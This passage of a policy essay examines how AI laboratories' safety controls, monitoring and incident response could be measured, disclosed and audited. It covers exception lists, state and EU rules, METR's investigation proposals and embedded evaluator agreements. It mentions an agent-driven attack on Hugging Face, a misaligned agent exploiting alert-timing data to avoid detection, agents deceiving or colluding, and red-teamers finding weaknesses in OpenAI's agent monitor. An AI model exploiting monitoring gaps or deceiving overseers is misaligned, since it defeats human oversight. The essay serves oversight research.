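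The average age of exceptions can be misleading. Ten exceptions, each 300 days old, are a clear warning. If managers add 90 that are five days old, the average falls to about 35 days while the old exceptions remain. Managers can also renew an exception to reset its age, or turn it into a standing rule, which removes it from the list. An auditor would have to compare the list with the permissions agents actually have.

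The laboratory should split all five figures by model version, because a quarterly average would obscure the sudden change when a new model arrives. None of the figures would directly show an agent's biases building up in the codebase and its tests. The second reviewers would have to check the tests as well as the code to detect that.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Publishing all this in detail could help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues accept that details of monitoring coverage, response times and sandbox exceptions may be security-sensitive. An intruder who knew that alerts wait longest on Sunday nights would know when to act, and a misaligned agent that found this information in the laboratory's files could use it in the same way.

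They therefore propose two tiers of disclosure. Public safety reports would contain aggregated or redacted figures, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would receive the full data in confidence. For example, the public might learn that staff acted on 90 per cent of serious alerts within an hour, while the auditor would see when each alert came and what staff did about it.

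This answers the objection only if the auditor can protect the data. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held several laboratories' exception lists would be a more attractive target. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on each laboratory's premises and leaving the raw data there.

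The public would also have to trust the summary. The auditor could help by recalculating the published figures from the raw records and stating publicly whether they are fair and whether the company has changed any definitions since the last report.

### What the current rules require

Carlucci and colleagues distinguish requirements that a control exist from requirements that it still work. A company can meet the first kind with a sufficiently detailed document, but it needs fresh data to meet the second. Carlucci and colleagues find that current regulation does not generally require companies to disclose such data.

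California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their controls. They must also report critical safety incidents and provide the state with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These come closer to evidence of how well the controls work, but incident reports are filed only after something has gone wrong, and the summaries describe the developer's own assessment. A company could comply without measuring how long its staff take to act on an alert.

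The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the code's safety chapter, companies also start from a framework, but they should periodically review whether it is still adequate and whether they have kept to it. This review comes closer to checking whether the controls still work. A company with good operational measures could use them in the review, but it could also rely on weaker evidence. Carlucci and colleagues add that neither the Californian nor the European rules define loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

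Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, by which time laboratories will probably have replaced their models several times. If auditors only compare a company's procedures with its published framework, they will miss any gaps in the framework itself, such as the lack of a rule on who may pause a model. They would learn much more by choosing 50 alerts at random and tracing what happened to each.

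The White House accord of September 2026 covers the right subject, safety controls. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls, which could include whether they still work. But the accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

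### Independent investigations after incidents

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, which independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth.

The Decoder lists the questions METR wants investigators to answer. The first group covers which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would address its causes.

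A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would retrain a model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour changed. This could help determine how much OpenAI's training contributed to the July accident, but it would be expensive for a large model.

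Most of these questions are about the agents. METR also wants staff interviews. Investigators should use them to ask who saw the first alert, what that person believed and who could have stopped the run, because even full access to the model would not reveal this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could examine the organisation before an accident. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that how a company runs and controls a model can matter as much to safety as the model's own properties. Its examples are whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

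Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give such evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's agreement with METR followed in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the agreements have considerably different terms.

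| Agreement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
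| OpenAI with Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms are the closest to the September promise, but they apply only to METR. CNA describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

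OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the company's access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's first assessment focuses on one large training run. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a hazard analyst would most want an embedded evaluator to check.

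OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for an analysis of work-as-done, because staff may hand over alerts, agree exceptions and voice doubts there without recording them anywhere else.

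By early December, OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access were already causing concern. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that they could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models might act against users, or whether its safeguards would detect it if they did.

Shorter exercises have produced useful evidence about particular controls. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same with some of Anthropic's monitoring in March, with a similar result. These tests show whether a monitor can catch a determined opponent when it is tested, which a published framework cannot show. But they would have to be repeated after major changes, and they don't show what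 staff do with the alerts.

### Confidentiality, liability and blame

Companies have good reasons to protect some information that an evaluator may need. For example, details of a model's training can be valuable to a competitor and can also explain why an agent behaves dangerously. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

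Under its terms, Transluce could not publish a finding that an internal-only model tended to behave like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would still receive the full findings. Transluce may also tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. This is useful because readers can at least see which questions remain open.

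The timing of disclosure can also cause disputes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit. There is less reason to delay reporting that nobody is responsible for pausing a model, although a company would probably prefer to correct that first too.

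Liability gives companies another reason to keep quiet. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company that keeps thorough records of near misses may worry that they will be used against it in court. American aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from civil suits for damages, though victims can still use other evidence. A similar rule for AI accidents could make companies more willing to cooperate, but legislators would have to keep it narrow enough that a company could not hide ordinary business records by giving them to an investigator.

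If a company ran its incident review through its lawyers, an exclusion like Anthropic's for legally privileged information could also prevent an embedded evaluator from reading the best account of what staff knew and decided.

Employees have their own reasons to be cautious about disclosure. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. The stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi expects them to discourage others from speaking openly, which seems likely.

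The rules for Apollo's interviews may add to the problem. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, so the company would learn of the approach first. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Confirmation protects against mistakes and rumours, and Apollo may disclose OpenAI's refusals to confirm. But an engineer who reported that the team routinely ignores a certain alert would be taking a personal risk, perhaps without any effect on the report.

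METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A laboratory could go further and, as in aviation, let staff report mistakes confidentially to an outside organisation. Pilots and other aviation workers can send such reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A laboratory's channel could cover dismissed alerts, rushed reviews and forgotten exceptions. It should not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and managers would have to accept that they will not learn who made each report.
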